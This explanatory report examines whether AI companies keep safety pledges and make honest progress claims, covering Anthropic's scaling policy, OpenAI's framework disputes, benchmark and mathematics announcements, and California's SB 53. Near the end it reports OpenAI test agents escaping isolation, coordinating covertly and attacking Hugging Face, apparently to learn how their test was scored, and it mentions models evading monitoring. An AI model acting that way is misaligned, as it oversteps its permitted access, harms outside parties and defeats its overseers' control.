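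Critics think the exit shows how little the pledge was worth. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, so critics can fairly ask what was new. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Anthropic's best answer is that it had expected governments and competitors to join in by the time it reached the hardest requirements. They didn't, which is a real change in circumstances but a foreseeable one.

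Anthropic owed people an explanation because it had wanted them to rely on the policy. It hoped to start a "race to the top", and it credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones and with informing legislation. It explained itself at length, but it published the new version on the day it took effect. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July. Anthropic keeps the old versions online and has published marked-up comparisons with many of the new ones, so outsiders can follow the changes if they keep checking.

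A strict pledge can also make a company's factual claims less reliable. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But if a company must stop whenever it judges its own model dangerous, it has a strong motive to judge otherwise. Loosening the pledge reduces that motive, but so would letting an outsider make the judgement.

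Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. But it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions restrict OpenAI much more than a general right to revise its commitments would.

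### What did OpenAI pledge?

Under the same framework, a model with High cybersecurity capability needs security controls and safeguards against misuse. It also needs safeguards against its own misaligned behaviour if OpenAI is to use it internally on a large scale. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company was treating as High, without the misalignment safeguards.

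OpenAI replied that it had needed them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card. It said the model hadn't shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests, and that its internal experts agreed, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of autonomous work.

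OpenAI based its reading on the words "in conjunction with" in the framework's description of two risks. One is that attackers could use the model to carry out far more attacks, and the other is that a model that also had long-range autonomy could get around OpenAI's own monitoring. If the misalignment safeguards are there only to prevent the second risk, it makes some sense to skip them for a model without long-range autonomy.

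But the critics seem to have the better reading. The list of required safeguards, in the next column, doesn't mention autonomy. Elsewhere, the framework lets OpenAI cite a model's lack of autonomy as one argument that it has dealt adequately with misalignment. That suggests the requirement applied whether or not the model had autonomy, and that OpenAI had to make this argument to meet it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written in April 2025, remarked in passing that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered misalignment safeguards. This is modest evidence of how an informed reader understood the rule before anyone had a stake in the answer.

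Even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI wrote it and could have made it clear. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it for the same reason. The Midas Project similarly said that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. OpenAI instead explained its reading in the system card it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. This doesn't show bad faith. OpenAI may have had the condition about autonomy in mind all along and expressed it badly, in which case it did what it had intended but not what it had led readers to expect.

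### Was OpenAI supposed to stop?

The framework has a stricter rule for models at the Critical level. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards and security controls would be good enough.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), several experts argued that this looked like Critical capability. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought that a plain reading of the definition supported this, but noted that it required a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", which left room for dispute. OpenAI didn't say whether the models met the standard, only that it was conducting a thorough review and would publish the results.

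OpenAI later said that it had assessed one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated the other, which it hadn't released or named. A company that pledges to stop if its model becomes too dangerous also takes on a duty to find out whether the model is too dangerous. Otherwise it could avoid stopping by never reaching a conclusion. OpenAI may have assessed the unnamed model properly, but it should have told the public what it found.

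OpenAI was more open about its next model, GPT-6 Astra. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 6 August that Astra might be Critical and announced this the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. However, the framework does not say to slow development.

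On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was indeed Critical, the first model it had put at that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also said that it had restarted the large run on 28 August and that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

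OpenAI can argue that it kept its pledge. The pledge required it to halt only until it had specified adequate safeguards, and on 7 August it listed stricter controls and stopped the work that didn't meet them. The delays were costly, and OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. A company that never meant to keep the pledge would probably have done less.

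A stricter reader would say that OpenAI kept developing a model it thought might be Critical, and that a list of new controls isn't the same as a standard for Critical models. When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, it said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August 2026, it still described that update as future work. The 2025 statement was a forecast rather than a promise, but OpenAI controlled whether it came true.

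I think OpenAI followed the purpose of its pledge more closely than its wording. The main problem with the pledge is that OpenAI could decide both when it had to stop and when it had done enough to start again. It could have answered much of the criticism by saying what the Critical standard was and when it had specified it.

### The promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government on matters such as testing their models, protecting them from theft and reporting on their risks. Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined whether the companies had kept these commitments.

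The research team divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the exact words of the commitments. For example, one question about the commitment to protect unreleased models was whether the company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every question, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

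The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. The companies did particularly badly on protecting their models from theft, for which 11 of them scored zero. (Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another, but the individual scores that they report imply 17.)

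A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its commitment. It doesn't prove that the company broke its word, because most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything. A company may also have good security reasons for not describing how it guards its models. High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, but several of them don't make models that produce them. Every company met the requirement to report what its models can do, which it would probably have done anyway to sell them.

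The commitments were often too vague to tell what would break them. For example, companies committed "generally" to protecting children. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point because it works with child-protection organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Disagreements about wording like this were a main reason the two scorers gave different scores.

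The companies stated that they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. By Marsili's definition, a company lied if it signed without intending to follow them. The scores can't show whether any company did this. But the wording also encouraged people to treat the commitments as a substitute for regulation until then, so the companies owed the public some account of what they had done. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies could publish a report, six months after making a commitment, on what they did to meet it. This would also help to show whether the commitment had changed anything.

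### Calling for a slower pace

On 5 November 2026 the independent evaluator METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

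This doesn't show that Anthropic broke a promise, though it looks hypocritical. Amodei's essay called on the whole industry to slow down, and the only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was admitting outside evaluators. It had already said in February that it couldn't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations by itself. METR's comparison also covers a whole year. METR worked with the company's data from mid-August to late October, so only about six weeks of that period came after the essay.

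Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, replied in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He cited the report as an example of why outside evaluators are useful. Anthropic had removed a lot of detail from it, partly for commercial reasons and partly to stop others copying what was speeding up its research. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its scaling policy.

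This defence of the report is reasonable, but people who took Amodei's essay seriously will also want to know what Anthropic would do differently if it were trying to slow down. If it would do nothing until the others agree, that is a coherent position, and the company should state it as plainly as it did in its February policy.

### Can ambitious goals improve conduct?

Some scholars would worry less about whether a company can keep its word from the start. Christensen and colleagues, for instance, think that goals like Carlsberg's on irresponsible drinking can give people something to hold a company to. Someone who tells her friends she will run a marathon may train harder as a result. If companies announced only what they were sure of achieving, their staff would have less to point to when arguing for a bigger safety budget.

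Anthropic makes a similar case for the goals in its new Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". One goal is to develop a way of attacking its own safeguards that works better than the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, who are rewarded for finding flaws. Anthropic says it will grade its progress openly, and hopes this will push its staff to do difficult work that competes with commercial priorities.

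The company's evidence is that its old policy pushed it to build better safeguards. But the old policy required those safeguards before a model could launch, so its success is better evidence that requirements work than that goals do. Missing a requirement delays a product, which tends to get more attention from management than the bad grade a team gets for missing a goal.

Ambitious talk can also discourage other people from acting. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company seem to be doing a great deal when it has changed nothing. A legislator who is misled this way may not bother to write a law.

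These problems are smaller when a company says clearly that a pledge is a goal and lets outsiders see whether the company is pursuing it. Anthropic has said it will try not to weaken its goals simply because it can't meet them, and will keep its old roadmaps online so people can check.

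## What is a company committed to when it reports progress?

Anthropic plans to grade its own progress towards its safety goals, and AI companies already publish figures on the speed of their research. These reports are assertions about the present, so in principle outsiders can check them sooner than they can check a pledge. But a progress claim can be true as worded and still mislead people.

Suppose Larkfield announces that its model now resolves 80 per cent of customer complaints. The announcement could mislead if Larkfield counted thank-you notes as complaints, let the model itself decide which complaints it had resolved, or left out every complaint that wasn't in English. Larkfield is answerable for the figure and for having measured it. By Camp's test, it may also be answerable for what any reasonable customer would take the figure to mean.

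To retract the claim, Larkfield has to tell people it was wrong. Quietly putting a new number on the website doesn't do that, because customers who saw the old number will keep relying on it.

### OpenAI's research intern

According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, Sam Altman predicted in October 2025 that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a stronger AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI said that "according to our measurements" it had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

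According to eWeek, Altman gave only a date and a job title in 2025. Some interns fetch data and others write a paper over the summer, so people could reasonably disagree about what would count as meeting the goal. The September definition is much more precise, but OpenAI used it to declare success in the same post. OpenAI wasn't obliged to reach its goal, but once it claimed to have done so, it owed readers an explanation of what the target had been.

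Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) complained that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. The grade may still be right, but the public can't learn much from it alone and has to look at the evidence.

Some of that evidence comes from an AI classifier that OpenAI used to judge whether its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had done what researchers asked. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. That figure covers only the successes, so if agents had succeeded at 60 per cent of these tasks, for example, they would have succeeded unaided at fewer than 30 per cent.

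These results are compatible with the definition. Human interns also need correcting, and "under human direction" can cover help along the way as well as instructions at the start. The word "can" leaves open how often the system succeeds. It may mean succeeding whenever one tries, as in "she can swim", or having succeeded once, as in "she can hit a bullseye". OpenAI acknowledged that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so they probably need at least as much on the multi-day tasks in the definition.

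OpenAI therefore asserted that it has a system able to do such tasks while people direct it. But the words "automated" and "intern" also suggest that a researcher can hand over a few days' work and come back for the result. To its credit, OpenAI published the evidence against that suggestion in the same post. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quoted the definition too, but readers who saw only the headline would have missed it.

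When OpenAI qualifies a claim with "according to our measurements," it commits itself to having measurements that support the claim. The phrase is an unusual hedge because it can also give people a reason to believe the speaker, as when a builder says that by her measurements the sofa will fit. OpenAI's readers have less reason to be reassured, because the company that took the measurements also wanted to meet the target.

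The post also reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends all night on a hopeless experiment raises the figure as much as one that makes a discovery in the same time. OpenAI warned that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't keep up with such measures.

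OpenAI would have to retract its claim if an audit found that the classifier had counted failures as successes, or that the system couldn't do the longer tasks. Missing the March 2028 goal wouldn't require a retraction. But if OpenAI announced next year that a better system was its first real research intern, it would be retracting this year's claim, even if it didn't call this a retraction.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

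In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, based on its own models' ratings of the work. The same month, it reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that the pace of its progress had shown no sustained doubling. These statements may seem to conflict, since a company whose AI leads a quarter of its research ought to be moving much faster.

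They don't conflict, for a reason that Anthropic had already come across. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that as Claude wrote more code, the people who had to review it became the bottleneck. Anthropic called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes this many times as fast:

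1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Suppose Claude's 26 per cent of the work used to take 26 per cent of the time, and Claude now does it instantly. The other 74 per cent still takes as long as before, so the whole process is only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74).

That calculation assumes that Claude doesn't speed up the work that people lead, which is unlikely. If people did their share one and a half times as fast with Claude's help, the whole process would be 1.5 ÷ 0.74, or about 2.03, times as fast. So the 26 per cent figure is compatible with a doubled pace and with a much smaller increase. Anyone who wants to know whether Anthropic's research has doubled in speed has to look at the system card's claim instead.

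The word "leads" probably misled more people than the number did. Someone who leads a project normally chooses its aims and answers for the result, so a reader could easily have pictured Claude deciding what Anthropic should study next. But Anthropic was describing work that people still supervised.

Using Claude to rate Claude's contribution is also risky, because a fairly accurate judge can still give a badly wrong total. Suppose Claude led 15 per cent of the work. A judge that correctly identified 90 per cent of that work, but also attributed 15 per cent of the human-led work to Claude, would put Claude's share at about 26 per cent (0.135 + 0.1275).

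Anthropic has a good reply to this worry, because it put Claude's share in February at under 1 per cent. If the same model judged both months, it can't have been mistaking 15 per cent of human-led work for Claude's in February. The model might still have become less accurate as Claude took a larger part in projects that people led. Anthropic could address this by having people rate a sample of the same work and publishing how often they agreed with the model.

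In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring it requires direct evidence from inside the companies. That seems right, and it is a good reason to let outsiders make some of the assessments. METR has since made some, and its estimate that the pace roughly doubled in a year may seem to contradict the system card.

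The estimate doesn't show that the card was wrong, because it covers only well-specified tasks and includes data from after the card came out. But "sustained" is hard to apply. If the pace doubled in August, nobody could have called the doubling sustained in September, and by the time anybody could, the card would be out of date. Anthropic should say how many months a doubling must last to count. It has promised its own analysis, and if that shows the doubling had already lasted long enough when the card was published, it should publish a retraction. If the doubling came later, an update would be enough.

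### Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of the games. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score".

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the foundation that makes the test, gives two sets of scores. They differ in the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees and remembers. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and leaves the model to decide which notes to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features that OpenAI designed, which preserve Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. The scores also depend on how much reasoning effort ARC Prize allowed the model:

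| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With no reasoning effort at all, Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its provider built for it, so neither column is the "true" score. Someone who plans to use Astra with those features has good reason to care about the second column. OpenAI also disclosed in a footnote that it had used its own harness, which it said better matched real-world performance. So its claim is true if "Astra" means the model together with that software.

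The comparison with other models is harder to defend. In the launch post, OpenAI lists Astra's 99.9 per cent beside 7.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the same harness, about eight times Sol's score rather than almost thirteen. That is still a large improvement, so OpenAI didn't need the unequal comparison. The post also lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2 per cent, but Nvidia later built a harness in which that model cleared every level.

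The Next Web admitted that its coverage of the launch had repeated the comparison without mentioning the harness. If technology journalists read the table that way, a reasonable customer probably would too. OpenAI therefore seems responsible for the implied comparison, even though the company never stated it and the footnote is accurate.

"Saturates" also suggests that the test has nothing left to measure. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, where Astra still missed 37 per cent of the marks. ARC Prize agreed that Astra had made a major advance, but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

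OpenAI made a bolder claim in the first line of its post, calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Further down, it reported results on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking that combines several tests. Astra scored 61.2, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7 and two other Claude models. "Most intelligent" could mean many things, and Astra led on many of the other tests, but OpenAI would have to explain why it prefers those tests to the Intelligence Index.

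According to The Next Web, Fortune compared archived copies of the post and found that OpenAI had changed five of the launch figures after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back again. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI thought it normal for scores to shift in the last hours before a launch, but suggested that companies should have to say what they changed when they revise a published figure.

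His suggestion is good. If readers can discover a correction only by comparing archived copies, the company hasn't retracted anything. OpenAI could correct the impression about ARC-AGI-3 without withdrawing the 99.9 per cent figure, by putting 62.7 per cent next to it and explaining which of the two to compare with Sol's.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it hadn't yet made public. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* it called them "a broad range of new mathematical results". It was more cautious in the repository that held the files, where it described them as raw research data and warned that some could contain errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The warning applied to results whose proofs OpenAI hadn't formalised, that is, translated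 into a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. OpenAI had formalised about 42 per cent of the main results.

This looks like a case of the preface paradox, which the philosopher David Makinson described in 1965. A historian has checked every sentence in her book, and she asserts each of them. In the preface, she writes that some errors surely remain, which is sensible because nearly every long book contains some. But this implies that at least one of the sentences she asserts is false, so she seems to have contradicted herself.

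Nothing is wrong with her degrees of belief. Suppose each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts has a 99 per cent chance of being right and errors occur independently. The chance that all of them are right is 0.99⁷²², or about 0.07 per cent, and we should expect about seven to be wrong. She can therefore be very confident of each manuscript and almost certain that they aren't all correct.

Acceptance is stricter than belief, because it extends to whatever plainly follows from what is accepted. A historian who accepted every sentence in her book would have to accept that the book has no errors. This is one reason to think that when she admits in the preface that there are errors, she is saying what she believes, and that accepting each sentence is something else she does when she writes the book.

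The historian can also assert each sentence while doubting that they are all true. She is answerable for each one, so if a reader challenges a date on page 212, she has to defend or correct it. But she hasn't taken responsibility for the claim that the book is free of errors, and her preface makes that clear. This works only if she doesn't know where the errors are. If she seriously doubted the date on page 212, a general apology in the preface wouldn't excuse printing it as fact.

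OpenAI's warning was weaker than the historian's, because saying that some proofs *could* contain errors is consistent with all of them being right. It was also more useful, because readers could see which results OpenAI had formalised and knew to be careful with the others.

But the historian had checked every sentence, whereas OpenAI acknowledged that the level of verification varied, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If a mathematician asks whether one of the unformalised theorems is true and OpenAI can answer that it doesn't know, then it hasn't asserted that theorem. It has only passed on what its model wrote, much as a police force might publish tips from the public. But then it shouldn't have announced "results", because mathematicians normally use that word for things somebody has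 proved.

OpenAI has been clearer about this on other occasions. In February it released *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which it described as "proof attempts" at ten research problems. That was a good choice of words, since Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported that one attempt OpenAI had been confident about turned out to be wrong. In August, with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, it took responsibility for the results being correct. If each of ten results has a 99 per cent chance of being right, there is about a 90 per cent chance that all of them are, so a company can reasonably vouch for the whole set. A company can't do that for 722 results, but OpenAI could have released fewer.

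OpenAI could also have asserted how many of the manuscripts were right. On the same assumptions, it could have said with great confidence that at least 650 were, without vouching for any particular one. It had made a claim of this kind on 21 September, when it wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its model "has now resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems". A claim like that can be true even if several of the proofs are wrong. But OpenAI hadn't yet published the proofs, so mathematicians couldn't check the claim.

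Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it. Errors in mathematics often cluster like this, so the assumption of independence was too simple. Clustering makes it more likely that all the manuscripts are right, but it doesn't change the expected number of errors.

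OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. The withdrawals were good retractions because OpenAI announced them in a public file, gave the reason and identified the papers that relied on the error. It thereby treated the manuscripts as claims it had to answer for, whatever it had called them in the repository. Withdrawing three papers doesn't retract the whole announcement, which would be undermined only if a large share of the results failed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

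The release may give a misleading idea of how good the model is at mathematics. International Business Times Australia reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. It helps that OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried, but according to Infobae, Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model couldn't solve, since otherwise mathematicians can't tell what kinds of problem the model fails on.

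*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts. A single prompt could be a one-line question or a long text full of hints, so nobody outside the company can tell how impressive this is.

OpenAI also wrote that the problems in its August release had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", but Scientific American reported experts' complaints that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. As with the Erdős posts, the mathematics could be right even if the description of the problems was wrong, and in that case OpenAI would need to retract only the description.

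A formal proof doesn't remove every doubt either. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid motion, along with a formal version in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If the Lean code does contain a solution, OpenAI can still claim that the problem is solved. But it can't cite that code as proof that the paper is correct, and readers who took it that way deserve a correction.

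On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe the basic forces of nature, exists as sound mathematics. It is keeping the 1,147-page proof private and has let five physicists decide when to release it. They say they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" first. OpenAI has therefore claimed a proof that its own reviewers aren't yet sure of and that nobody else can check. It could have said that its model had produced what it believed to be a proof, and that experts were reviewing it.

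## What do the law and the courts hold companies to?

A company that exaggerates its mathematical results usually risks little more than embarrassment, but California can sue a company that makes a false statement about how dangerous its models are.

### California's ban on false statements

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States and notes that Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before.

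SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report on the risks of their models. It also forbids them to make any "materially false or misleading statement" (quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) about catastrophic risk from their models, how they manage that risk, or whether they follow their own framework. A false statement is usually material in law if it would matter to a reasonable person's decisions, so a trivial slip doesn't count.

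The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the Act lists, such as expert help with a weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The ban would cover Larkfield's claim that its model can't help build a weapon, but not its claim to resolve 80 per cent of customer complaints.

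The ban doesn't apply to a statement that a company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists this exception among the changes that narrowed the bill before it passed. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the same analysis. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

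A company needs both good faith and reasonable grounds to use the exception. Suppose that Larkfield has said its model cannot help build a weapon, and that in fact it can. Whether the exception protects Larkfield depends on how it came to make the claim:

| What happened before the announcement | What philosophers would call it | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The testers told the directors that the model could help | A lie | No, because Larkfield lacked good faith |
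| Nobody checked | Bullshit | No, because the claim had no reasonable basis |
| The testers trusted a test that was plainly too easy | An honest mistake | No, because trusting the test wasn't reasonable |
| The testers ran the best tests anyone knew of, and these missed the ability | An honest mistake | Yes |

SB 53 therefore covers much more than lying. The Attorney General doesn't have to prove that Larkfield disbelieved its own claim, because liability depends on what grounds the company had for it. This avoids the question of what it takes for a company to disbelieve something, on which philosophers disagree. The requirement is close to the duty to give reasons that Marsili describes, except that the Attorney General can enforce it in court.

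The ban also covers misleading statements, so it avoids the dispute over Nicotella, the company that truthfully advertised its smoke as safe while hiding an exploding battery. Marsili and Lackey disagree about whether Nicotella asserted that its device was safe. Under a rule like California's, the question would be whether customers were likely to form a false belief that mattered to them.

In one respect, SB 53 is narrower than the philosophers' idea of lying. If Larkfield's managers believe that the model can help build a weapon and announce that it can't, they have lied on Marsili's account even if the announcement turns out to be true. SB 53 bans only false or misleading statements. The Attorney General could still argue that the true announcement misled people by suggesting that Larkfield's tests supported it.

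It is less clear whose good faith counts. In Hyska's story about the drug company, the spokeswoman sincerely guessed that the pill was safe when crushed, while most of the board believed it wasn't. American courts have disagreed about a similar problem under other laws. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court accepted that a bank knows whatever its employees collectively know. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), another appeals court refused to let the government prove a company's guilty knowledge by combining what its employees knew. SB 53's second requirement, reasonableness, makes this disagreement less important. Whatever a court decided about good faith, it would be hard to call the spokeswoman's answer reasonable when the company's own tests contradicted it.

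### How a planning assumption would fare

OpenAI's announcement that it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High falls within SB 53 because it describes how the company manages risk and applies its framework. OpenAI wouldn't breach the law's ban on false or misleading statements merely because the model proved harmless. It would breach the ban if it hadn't applied the safeguards it described, or if it had conclusive evidence about the model when it said it was uncertain.

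The ban on misleading statements is more useful against convenient assumptions. Suppose Larkfield leaves its model unguarded, and its framework includes the assumption that nobody can steal it. If the company has no reason to think theft unlikely, the Attorney General could call the framework misleading, even though Larkfield never asserted that theft was impossible. Larkfield couldn't easily use the exception, because it would have to show that the statement was reasonable.

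SB 53 also lets the state penalise a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, whatever the company has said about it. In effect, a published framework binds the company until the company changes it. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which is roughly what we would expect from anyone who revises a pledge that others rely on. The law doesn't stop a company from writing a weak framework, and a company accused of breaking a vague one, as the Midas Project accused OpenAI, can argue that its own reading was reasonable.

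### Does the ban reward silence?

Imagine that a podcast invites Larkfield's head of safety to talk about the new model. She thinks there is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that it could help a trained chemist, and she wants to say so. Larkfield's lawyers don't know how a court would read a casual remark about catastrophic risk, but they know that nobody can sue her for declining. They advise her to decline, and the public learns less about the danger because of a law meant to inform it.

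The exception should protect her if she reports honestly what the testers found, and the penalty is small for the companies that would face it. SB 53 counts a developer as large if it earns more than $500 million a year, so a million-dollar fine is less than 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue. But a lawsuit by the state costs a company more than the fine, and cautious lawyers will take that into account.

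Large developers must disclose some information, however. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains that when a company releases a model, it has to publish the results of its catastrophic risk assessments and say whether outsiders took part. It can do this in a system card. ZwillGen, another law firm, adds that companies may redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law probably still discourages some companies from saying more than it requires.

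The objection is strongest for models that a company uses only internally. Before SB 53 passed, legislators dropped the requirement to publish risk assessments for these models. Companies instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The rules on reporting incidents leave a similar gap. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a developer must report losing control of a model only if this caused death or bodily injury, though it must also report some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A company could repeatedly lose control of its agents during testing without having to tell the public. But if it reassures the public about its testing, it is answerable for what it says.

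### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a research environment. They spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI says it realised it had lost control of them only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI published its own technical report and called the attack a "warning shot".

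On 16 November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

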